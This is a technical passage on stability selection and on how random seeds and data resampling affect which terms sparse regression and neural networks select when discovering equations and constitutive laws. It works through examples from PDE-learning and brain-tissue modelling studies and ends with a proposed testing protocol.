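All these rules choose one model from a single data set. Stability selection, the method that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed, looks for terms that survive in many parts of the data:

1. Draw half of the data points at random, without replacement.
2. Fit the model to this half at every λ on the grid, and record each support.
3. Repeat with new random halves, about 100 times.
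4. For each term and each λ, compute the selection frequency, the share of halves in which the term survived.
5. Keep every term whose frequency reaches a threshold π for at least one λ.

A refit on all the data then gives the final coefficients. According to Meinshausen and Bühlmann, thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9 tend to give similar results. For the vitamin data, at least four of the six intact genes could be distinguished from the shuffled ones in the plot of selection frequencies, compared with only three in the ordinary lasso path.

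### The bound on false selections

Under certain assumptions, the expected number of false terms that stability selection keeps is at most

q² / ((2π − 1)p)

Here p is the number of candidate terms and q is the average number of terms that a half-sample selects anywhere on the λ grid. For p = 100, q = 10 and π = 0.9, the bound is 1.25.

The formula follows from splitting the data into two halves that share no points. If a false term is no more likely to be selected than a term picked at random, its probability of surviving in one half is at most q/p, or 10%. If the data points are independent, its probability of surviving in both halves is at most 10% × 10% = 1%. A term that survives in 90% of all halves must survive in both halves of at least 80% of the splits. The probability that a false term reaches 90% is therefore at most 1%/0.8 = 1.25%, and with no more than 100 false terms, the expected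 number that do is at most 1.25.

Besides independent data points, the calculation needs two assumptions. The first is that the method does no worse than random guessing, an assumption Meinshausen and Bühlmann consider harmless. The second is that the false terms are exchangeable, meaning that the method is equally likely to select any of them. They concede that this second assumption is stronger than one would wish.

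A library of functions usually violates exchangeability. If the true term is sin x and the data lie near zero, a false x term will survive far more often than a false x² term. Measurements from a time series are not independent either, because neighbouring points carry almost the same information, and a random split into halves often separates them.

The bound is also of little use when the library is small. For the eight terms of the constitutive network, with q = 4 and π = 0.9, the bound is 2.5 false terms, more than half of the four selected on average. With the same π, the bound falls to 1 only if no more than about 2.5 terms are selected per half-sample on average.

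### Collinear terms in half-samples

When a false term resembles a combination of true ones, the lasso may select it in almost every half-sample. Meinshausen and Bühlmann address this with the randomised lasso, which multiplies the penalty on each term by a random factor in every fit. Suppose the law is 2x₁ + 1.5x₂, the data have no noise, and x₃ again has a correlation of 0.6 with both terms. The ordinary lasso then keeps x₃ at every weak penalty. If each of the three penalties instead doubles with a probability of one half, x₃ survives only when its own penalty is less than 0.6 times the sum of the other two. This happens in five of the eight equally likely combinations, so under a weak penalty x₃ has a selection frequency of 62.5%, while x₁ and x₂ reach 100%. A threshold of 0.8 therefore selects only the true terms, x₁ and x₂.

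Meinshausen and Bühlmann proved that the randomised lasso can find the true terms even when Zhao and Yu's condition fails, as long as the true coefficients are large enough and the terms are not too strongly collinear. On the vitamin data, all six intact genes reached high frequencies before any shuffled gene did.

Stability selection is still unreliable when two terms are nearly identical, as x and sin x are between −0.5 and 0.5. One example is a data set of 100 measurements of sin x on this interval, with noise of standard deviation 0.1, where whichever of x and sin x fits better is selected on each half-sample. At a threshold of 0.8, stability selection keeps sin x in about 25% of such data sets and the false term x in about 16%. It keeps neither in the remaining 59%, because neither is selected in at least 80% of the half-samples. The false term can be selected that often because all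 the half-samples come from the same 100 measurements and share their random errors.

One can instead count how often at least one term in a group of similar terms survives, as Meinshausen and Bühlmann mention. In this example, the group of x and sin x would have a frequency of 100%. This describes the evidence fairly, because the data require one of the two terms but do not determine which.

### The stability of the whole support

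Individual frequencies can look convincing while the rest of the support keeps changing. Nouraie and Muller (2024), in *On the Selection Stability of Stability Selection and Its Applications*, therefore apply an existing measure of overall stability:

1 − (average variance of the selections) / ((q/p)(1 − q/p))

Each selection counts as 1 if the term survives in a half-sample and 0 if it does not. Here q is the average number of terms selected at a single λ. The measure is 1 if every half-sample gives the same support and about 0 if the supports agree no more than random ones would. Suppose that, of eight candidate terms, two always survive, four survive half the time and two never do. The variance averaged over the eight terms is then 0.125, q is 4, and the stability is 0.5.

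Nouraie and Muller propose using the smallest λ whose stability is at least 0.75. They tested this on simulated data with 50 measurements and 500 candidate variables, of which two were true. The λ with the lowest cross-validation error had a stability below 0.4, and the one-standard-error rule gave poor to intermediate stability. Under all three rules, both true variables survived in at least 99.4% of the half-samples, so the instability came from false variables that were selected in some half-samples and not in others.

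On 71 real samples from the vitamin project, Nouraie and Muller found no λ that gave a stability of at least 0.75. At their fallback λ, the stability was only slightly above 0.2, and the most frequently selected gene survived in 61% of the half-samples. They conclude that one should check the overall stability before interpreting any single variable.

### Tests on differential equations

Maddu, Cheeseman and colleagues (2019), in *Stability selection enables robust learning of partial differential equations*, applied the method to laws for quantities that vary in space and time. They used sparse regression on a table of candidate terms, without a neural network. The regression was a form of L0 regression that repeatedly sets small coefficients to zero and refits the others. They took 250 half-samples, tried 20 values of λ, and applied a threshold of 0.8 at the smallest λ instead of at each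 term's best one.

The simplest test was Burgers' equation, a model of a flow that steepens and spreads:

uₜ = −u·uₓ + 0.1uₓₓ

With 19 candidate terms and 250 data points, the method selected exactly the two true terms at noise levels up to 5%. At 5% noise, the refitted coefficients were −0.962 and 0.097. The method also found the four terms of an equation for swirling flow among 48 candidates, using 500 points. For two reacting chemicals in three dimensions, it recovered the equation for one chemical from 69 candidates and 400 points, with up to 6% noise. It did not fully recover the equation for the other chemical, which diffused very slowly.

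Maddu and colleagues also measured how much data the method needs. For a 90% success rate, it needed about 70 points for Burgers' equation without noise and 200 with noise, and about 200 and 400 for the chemical equation. But they counted a run as a success if any λ on the grid gave the right terms. A user who does not know the equation cannot tell which λ that is, so these sample sizes are optimistic.

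Maddu and colleagues' application to real data shows that the most stable model can be incomplete. They studied two proteins that divide the surface of a worm embryo between them. Earlier experiments had shown that flows along the surface help to trigger this pattern. With 500 data points, terms for flow and diffusion had high selection frequencies for one of the proteins, but models containing them were inconsistent across sample sizes. A simpler model with only reaction terms was selected every time with more than 800 points. It reproduced the sizes of the two regions but got the timing of one protein wrong, which they attribute to the missing flow.

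In *Learning physically consistent mathematical models from data using group sparsity*, Maddu, Cheeseman and colleagues (2020) added prior knowledge by making related terms enter or leave the model together. This study also used regression without a neural network. One test was a signalling pathway in cells, described by four equations with 19 candidate terms each. Because mass is conserved, a term that removes a molecule in one equation must add it in another. With such terms grouped, stability selection found the correct model in all 20 repetitions at every noise level once there were more than 200 data points. Without groups, no value of λ recovered the correct model from data with 10% noise.

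This comparison favors the grouped method because the four groups contained exactly the eight true terms. In a fairer test, Maddu and colleagues used two chemicals whose equations have the same form when the chemicals' roles are swapped. They paired every candidate term in one equation with its counterpart in the other, so the groups did not reveal which terms were true. With 10% noise, the paired version still recovered the model over a wide range of λ, while the unpaired version failed.

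### Counting recurrence over thresholds and data systems

Zhong and colleagues (2026) use a neural network to reconstruct a continuous field from measurements at a few sensors or a few moments. They then freeze the network and select terms by applying sparse regression to the reconstruction. To avoid differentiating the field, they average the candidate equation over many small patches of space and time, each of which gives one row of data. Shifting the grid of patches produces a new set of rows from the same field.

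They run the regression on 12 such systems with seven thresholds each, which gives 84 supports. A term has to appear in at least half of them. They refit the supports that contain only such terms on another system, compute the errors on seven more, and apply the one-standard-error rule. In the table, KS is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, a model of unstable flame fronts, and AD is an equation for a substance that drifts and spreads. Each entry is the number of runs out of five with exactly the right terms:

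| Threshold, relative to the base value | KS, 20% of sensors | KS, 20% of times | AD, 20% of sensors | AD, 20% of times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven, with recurrence | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A low threshold left false terms in the flame equation, and a high one deleted true terms from the drift equation. Counting how often terms recurred succeeded in all 20 runs. The base threshold, which the researchers had tuned on other runs, succeeded in 19, so the main benefit of counting is that it works even when the threshold is badly chosen.

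The 12 data systems all come from one reconstruction, so they share its errors. When Zhong and colleagues replaced their network with a more ordinary one of similar size, the same selection procedure recovered the flame equation in only three of five runs with 20% of the sensors and one of five with 20% of the time points. Their own network recovered a third equation, which describes shallow-water waves, with 10% of the sensors, but in only one of five runs with 5%.

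Zhong and colleagues also tracked the support in older methods that train the field and the equation together. One of these, Weak-PDE-LEARN, found the right four terms of the drift equation in all five runs but lost them before training ended. In one run they appeared at epoch 92, but only two of them remained by epoch 5,000. The support in such methods depends on when training stops, as well as on the penalty and the data.

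### Selection frequencies for a network

None of these tests resampled the data to select terms inside a trained network. This would be straightforward in principle for a constitutive network, because each term has a fixed place. In an equation learner, the same sine may appear in a different unit after each run, so the user has to compare formulas instead of weight positions and treat equivalent formulas as the same even when they are written differently.

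Repeating the fit takes much more computing time for a neural network than for regression. One hundred half-samples and ten values of λ require 1,000 training runs, which would take about two days at three minutes per run. If each run also starts from different random weights, the selection frequency reflects both the data and the seed. Fixing the seed isolates the effect of the data, but the result then applies to only one set of starting weights. McCulloch and colleagues instead varied both the starting weights and the penalty in an experiment on brain tissue.

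## Whether the same terms return when training is repeated

Two training runs with the same data, penalty and program can produce different formulas when they use different random seeds, because the seed determines the starting weights. If another seed gives different terms, the terms in a published formula are partly due to chance.

### Why identical data can give different supports

The random seed does not affect which terms survive if the penalised loss has a single minimum and training reaches it. The lasso meets this condition when its list of terms is fixed and no terms are exactly collinear, but networks often do not meet it.

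One reason repeated training can return different terms is that the loss can have several minima. Suppose two candidate terms have identical values at every data point, their coefficients should add up to about 1, and the penalty is L0.5. If a run starts with coefficients of 0.6 and 0.4, only the first term survives, because the penalty is steeper for the smaller weight and drives it to zero. Swapping the starting values leaves only the second term. Weights inside a function, such as the frequency of a sine, create further minima. A run that starts near the right frequency will find it, while another may end with a polynomial that approximates the sine.

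Training can also stop before it reaches the minimum. For example, if x and sin x are each scaled so that their squared values average 1 between −0.5 and 0.5, exchanging one term for the other barely changes the loss. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 soon reaches the right sum of the two coefficients, but after 10,000 steps it has corrected only about 6% of the error in how that sum is divided between them. The division still depends almost entirely on the starting weights.

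Small differences in coefficients between runs can change which terms survive a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.001, if a coefficient ends at 0.0011 in one run and 0.0009 in another, its term appears in the first formula but not the second.

### Selection frequency and overlap

Stability selection computes how often each term is selected across subsamples of the data. The same calculation works across training runs with different random seeds, where a term that survives in 90 of 100 runs has a selection frequency of 0.9.

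Overlap compares two whole supports:

overlap = number of shared terms / number of terms in either support

Suppose one run keeps x² and sin x, and another keeps x², x and x³. They share one of four distinct terms, so their overlap is 0.25. The overlap ranges from 0, when two runs share no terms, to 1, when they keep exactly the same terms. For more than two runs, one can average the overlap over all pairs.

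The frequency of each term may not show which terms survive together. If half the runs keep only term A and the other half keep only term B, both terms have a frequency of 0.5. They also have a frequency of 0.5 if half the runs keep both terms and the other half keep neither. Listing each full set of surviving terms, with the number of runs that ended in it, distinguishes the two cases.

### What average weights can hide

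Papers often summarise repeated runs by the mean and standard deviation of each weight. Suppose that 50 of 100 runs return 0.8A and the other 50 return 0.8B. Both weights then have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4. A bar chart of the means suggests the formula

ŷ = 0.4A + 0.4B

which no run found. Checking the prediction error would not expose the mistake. The averaged formula predicts the average of the two real formulas, and its mean squared error is never higher than the average of their errors. It may even fit better than both.

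If a paper gives only the mean m and the standard deviation s of a weight, a reader can still put a lower limit on the selection frequency:

frequency ≥ m² / (m² + s²)

The two sides are equal if the weight has the same value in every run that keeps it. In the example, the limit is 0.16/0.32 = 0.5, which is the true frequency.

### One hundred runs on brain tissue

In October 2023, McCulloch and colleagues tested how much the terms of a constitutive network depend on its starting weights. The data came from earlier experiments on 5 mm cubes of human grey matter. They averaged the stress over 15 specimens in tension, 17 in compression and 35 in shear, which gave three curves with 17 points each. The deformations were small, with stretches between 0.9 and 1.1 and shear up to 0.2.

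They trained both of their eight-term networks, one based on invariants and the other on stretch powers. For each network they tried three penalties (L0.5, L1 and L2) at four strengths (0, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1). They ran each combination 100 times with different starting weights, for a total of 1,200 runs per network. The data error was the sum of the mean squared errors in tension, compression and shear, with the stresses in each test divided by the largest one measured.

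| Network | L0.5 and L1, strong penalty | L2, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Invariants | one term, usually either [I₂ − 3] or exp([I₂ − 3]) | six terms |
| Stretch powers | few terms, with a clear preference for the exponent −8 | all eight terms |

(Here exp([I₂ − 3]) is short for the term whose energy is c[exp(a(I₂ − 3)) − 1].)

Without a penalty, the invariant network had four dominant terms, all of them in I₂. As the L0.5 or L1 penalty grew, all but a few runs ended with one of the two one-term formulas. McCulloch and colleagues attribute the alternation between these formulas to the local minima of this nonlinear problem. They plot the weights as means and standard deviations, so someone who looked only at the plot could mistake the result for a formula with both terms. They do not give the number of runs that ended with each term.

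The L2 runs agreed with one another better, consistently removing [I₁ − 3] and its exponential and keeping the other six terms. But one of the dominant terms was an exponential of [I₁ − 3]², and none of the best formulas with one or two terms contains I₁. The penalty can therefore make the same terms return reliably even when some of them are not needed to fit the data.

A smaller experiment shows how L2 can add a term. With only [I₁ − 3] and [I₂ − 3] available and no penalty, the best coefficients for the brain data were 0 and 0.84. When McCulloch and colleagues applied a strong L2 penalty, or a penalty with another power above 1, both coefficients were positive and similar in size, the first between 0.26 and 0.36 and the second between 0.27 and 0.47.

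### Two names for nearly the same function

The two formulas that the runs alternated between have no term in common, so their overlap is 0. Yet over the tested range they describe almost the same material. McCulloch and colleagues do not make this comparison, but it follows from the weights in their table. Fitted alone and without a penalty, the two terms are

ψ = 0.840(I₂ − 3)

ψ = 0.923[exp(0.898(I₂ − 3)) − 1]

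with energies in kilopascals. In the experiments, I₂ − 3 reached only 0.026 in tension, 0.035 in compression and 0.04 in shear. At 0.04, the energies are 0.0336 and 0.0338. Over the whole range they differ by at most 1.3%, and the stresses by at most 2.3%. The exponent is never larger than 0.036, so the exponential is nearly a straight line.

The penalty changes the weights but not this conclusion. One published run with a strong L1 penalty produced a term with an amplitude of 0.246 and a rate of 2.99. A linear term with a coefficient of 0.76 gives an energy within about 3% of that term's energy.

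In the table of two-term formulas, the pair [I₂ − 3] and [I₂ − 3]² has a data error of 0.033, and so does the pair of their exponentials. The two formulas share no term, but their stresses never differ by more than about 0.3% in the tested range. Comparing only which terms survived would therefore show complete disagreement between two formulas that no measurement in these experiments could distinguish.

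The choice between the linear term and the one-term exponential matters outside the tested range. At a shear of 1, five times the largest tested value, the exponential gives 2.4 times the stress of the linear term.

### What the exhaustive search preferred

To check the penalised runs, McCulloch and colleagues also carried out an L0 search. Of the 255 possible formulas, they trained the 8 with one term and the 28 with two, and compared the data errors:

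| Formula | Data error | Typical error per test |
|---|---|---|
| [I₂ − 3]² | 0.059 | 14% |
| exp([I₂ − 3]) | 0.069 | 15% |
| [I₂ − 3] | 0.071 | 15% |
| [I₁ − 3], the neo-Hookean law | 0.092 | 18% |
| exp([I₂ − 3]) and exp([I₂ − 3]²) | 0.033 | 10% |

(The last column divides the data error by three and takes the square root. It is a percentage of the largest stress in a test.)

The search selected the square of I₂ − 3, which was not among the two usual results of the L1 runs. This difference is largely due to scale. Because I₂ − 3 is at most 0.04, its square is at most 0.0016, so the squared term needs a coefficient of 19.6, while the linear term needs 0.84. At an L1 strength of 0.1, the penalties on these coefficients are 1.96 and 0.084. Adding the data error brings the linear term's total to 0.155. To match that total, the squared term would need a coefficient below 1, about a twentieth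 of the value that fits the data. This calculation also uses the published table and is not in the paper. It implies that, with an L1 penalty on the coefficients, the linear term would have the lower total at any strength above about 0.0006.

McCulloch and colleagues recommend dividing each weight by its value in the best one-term fit before penalising it. This would give the linear and squared terms the same penalty. In a test with ten runs per setting, the normalised penalty removed terms at lower strengths. McCulloch and colleagues report how many terms survived and how well the formulas fitted, but not which terms survived, so it is unclear whether the squared term did better.

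With an L0 penalty, the choice between one term and two depends on a single number. The best one-term formula has a total loss of 0.0594 + α, and the best two-term formula has 0.0328 + 2α, where α is the penalty strength. The two are equal at

α = 0.0594 − 0.0328 = 0.0266

Below this value the two-term formula wins, and above it the one-term formula does.

The search still depends on how well training fits the weights inside the exponentials, and the table suggests that it missed the best one. In one of the two-term fits, the coefficient of the other term came out as zero. What remains is a single exponential of I₂ − 3 with a rate of 3.19 and a data error of 0.063, lower than the 0.069 listed for that term on its own. A much steeper exponential should do better still:

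ψ = 0.02[exp(25(I₂ − 3)) − 1]

This one-term formula's stresses differ from those of the two-term formulas by at most 5% of the largest stress in each test. Its data error should therefore be below 0.05, which would make it the best one-term formula, and the switch would probably happen at a lower α. Trying every possible set of terms removes chance from the selection, but each fit can still stop at a poor solution.

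A low error also does not show which term is physically reasonable. If the energy is proportional to [I₂ − 3]², the shear stress is proportional to the cube of the shear, so the tissue would have no stiffness at the start of the deformation. At a shear of 0.02, the squared term gives about a fiftieth of the stress of the linear term.

For longer lists of terms, McCulloch and colleagues suggest starting with the best single term and adding one term at a time. With eight terms, this takes at most 8 + 7 + … + 1 = 36 fits, instead of the 255 needed to try every combination. It can miss the best formula, because the best pair of terms may not include the best single term.

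### When every run finds the same term

The network of stretch powers has no weights inside its functions, so its data error has a single minimum. McCulloch and colleagues found similar terms in repeated runs, and the exponent −8 dominated under all three penalties. The result under L0.5 still sometimes alternated between two one-term formulas, because that penalty creates its own local minima.

The exponent −8 is the lowest in the library. McCulloch and colleagues take its selection as a sign that the best exponent lies outside the library, and earlier studies that fitted the exponent freely to brain data found values of −18 and −19. Every run returned −8 because no lower exponent was available. Extending the library could have revealed this, but repeating the training with more seeds could not.

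The L1 penalty also favours large exponents. For small deformations, the stiffness of a term with exponent n and coefficient w is proportional to n²w. A term with exponent −8 can therefore provide the same stiffness as one with exponent −2 with a sixteenth of the coefficient and a sixteenth of the penalty. The published coefficient for exponent −8 is 0.0534. Multiplying it by 16 gives 0.85, close to the 0.84 that the search found for [I₂ − 3], the term with exponent −2. Part of the agreement between runs may therefore come from the scale of the terms. Normalising them before training would show how much.

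### Newer tests

In their March 2026 study of Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, Sovrano and colleagues started from a reference configuration and changed one setting at a time. They tried five hidden-layer widths, four penalty strengths, three different numbers of pruning rounds and three seeds. The seed determined both the starting weights and the split into training and test data, so the effects of the two cannot be separated.

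Some methods depended heavily on the seed. For one of the ten equations, the kinetic energy formula ½m(u² + v² + w²), the program's mean squared test error averaged 1,310 over the three seeds when it matched each learned curve to a function separately, with a standard deviation of 2,210. For the greedy method, the figures were 0.74 and 0.39. The standard deviation of three positive numbers cannot exceed 1.73 times their mean. Here the ratio is 1.69, so a single run must account for nearly all the error of the first method.

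These errors do not show whether two seeds selected the same functions. Sovrano and colleagues examined the formulas only by eye, and they list measuring the overlap between selected functions as future work. They also point out that changing one choice at a time cannot reveal choices that fail in combination, such as a wide network with a strong penalty.

The noise test that Geisler and colleagues published in November 2026 also tested the effect of the random seed, because the five networks at each noise level had different starting weights. Some networks ended with one component instead of two when the noise was 5% or more. The paper plots the mean and standard deviation of the error but does not count how often the structure changed.

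Geisler and colleagues also used starting weights that were only partly random. They shrank some of the amplitudes so that different components initially emphasized different deformation measures. This makes sense for finding a good formula, but it probably makes the runs more alike than fully random starting weights would.

*UNIDE* (Xie, 2026), also from November, measured the terms themselves. It trains a network on simulated data from six families of differential equations. Given a new data set, UNIDE first reduces the noise. The network then estimates which of 12 candidate terms belong in the equation, and regression fits their coefficients and removes terms that contribute little. The network's weights are not the formula's coefficients, but one can still test whether retraining the network changes the terms.

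The test used 900 simulated data sets and counted how often the program found exactly the right terms. At 80% noise (a standard deviation 0.8 times that of the data itself), the success rate averaged 89% over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. For Burgers' equation alone, the rate ranged from 0 to 88%, depending on the seed. This variation is only partly visible in the overall average because Burgers' equation makes up just a sixth of the test, so a drop from 88% to 0 on that equation lowers the overall rate by about 15 points.

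In most of the errors on Burgers' equation, uₓ replaced u·uₓ. The other term, uₓₓ, was correct, so the recovered and true supports share one of three distinct terms, an overlap of 1/3. The resulting equation describes a substance that drifts and spreads instead of a flow that steepens.

Xie also kept the trained network fixed and added new random noise to the same 900 data sets. Over three repetitions at 80% noise, between 92.1% and 92.6% of the results were exact. Retraining the network therefore mattered much more than changing the noise. The five seeds may understate the variation, because all five runs used the same noise-reduction network and began from the same pretrained weights. The main results come from a seed that Xie had fixed in advance, which was the best of the five at 80% noise and the worst at 50%.

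| Study | Seeds | Also varied | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCulloch and colleagues | 100 | type and strength of penalty | average weights, number of terms |
| Sovrano and colleagues | 3 | width, λ, pruning rounds | prediction error |
| Geisler and colleagues | 5 | noise | prediction error, with examples of structures |
| Xie | 5 | noise | exact recovery of terms |

Three or five seeds can reveal that a result is unstable, but they are too few to show that it is stable. If all n runs return the same set of terms, we can be 95% confident only that at least 0.05^(1/n) of all seeds would return that set. This lower bound is 37% for three runs, 55% for five, 86% for 20 and 95% for 59.

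### Agreement of terms and agreement of functions

Overlap shows whether two runs use the same terms, but checking whether they describe the same relationship requires comparing their predictions. A simple measure is the typical difference between the two formulas' outputs over a fixed set of inputs, divided by the typical size of the output. This is best computed separately for inputs within the range of the data and inputs beyond it.

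Neither kind of agreement implies the other, as the brain formulas show:

| Two formulas | Overlap | Largest difference in stress, tested range |
|---|---|---|
| [I₂ − 3]; exp([I₂ − 3]) with rate 0.898 | 0 | 2.3% |
| [I₂ − 3] and [I₂ − 3]²; the exponentials of both | 0 | 0.3% |
| exp([I₂ − 3]) with rate 0.898; the same term with rate 25 | 1 | 58% |

In the last row, both formulas keep the same term, so their supports would count as identical. But the steeper formula starts out 40% softer than the other and ends up 58% stiffer. A comparison of supports should therefore list the inner weights as well as the names of the terms.

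Supports are even harder to compare in layered networks. The KAN that Bagrow and Bongard trained on sin(x)/x could split the product in infinitely many ways without changing its predictions. Networks trained from two different seeds could therefore learn the same function and have no curve in common. As with equation learners, one has to compare the written formulas and also check their predictions against each other numerically.

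### A test protocol

The tests described so far vary the seed, the penalty or the data, but rarely all three together. A more complete test would train the network at every combination of λ, seed and data subsample:

1. Fix everything else in advance, including the candidate terms, their scaling, the number of training steps and the cutoff. Also set aside some data for measuring the error.
2. Choose, for example, five values of λ, ten seeds and ten random halves of the remaining data. Use the same ten seeds for every half. This gives 500 runs, or about 25 hours at three minutes each.
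3. After each run, save the support, the inner weights, the penalised loss and the held-out error after a refit. Count failed runs as results instead of leaving them out.
4. For each λ, list every complete support with the number of runs that ended in it, and give the selection frequency of each term.
5. Compute the average overlap twice, first for pairs of runs with the same data and different seeds, then for pairs with the same seed and different data.
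6. Compute the agreement of the predictions for the same pairs, within the range of the data and beyond it.
7. Fit all formulas with one or two terms directly, from several starting points, and compare their errors with those of the penalised runs.

If seeds trained on the same data give supports with little overlap, comparing their penalised losses helps to find the cause. When one support has a clearly lower loss than the others, the other runs have stopped in worse solutions, and the user can train from several seeds and keep the run with the lowest loss. When different supports have nearly the same loss, more seeds will not help, because the loss does not distinguish between them. If their predictions also agree, the result is best reported as a group of interchangeable terms, such as "[I₂ − 3] or its exponential".

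If training with different seeds gives the same terms but training on different halves of the data does not, the formula depends on which measurements were in the sample. More data may help, especially from a wider range. New data are most useful where the competing formulas' predictions differ most, so comparing predictions beyond the current range shows where to measure next. For the two one-term brain formulas, that would be at larger deformations.

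The 100 runs at each λ are not independent, because each data half is used for ten runs and the halves overlap. It is therefore better to report how often a term survives on each half as well as overall. For example, a term has an overall frequency of 0.5 if it survives in all ten runs on five halves and in none on the other five, in which case its survival depends on the data. It has the same overall frequency if it survives in five of the ten runs on every half, but then its survival depends on the seed.
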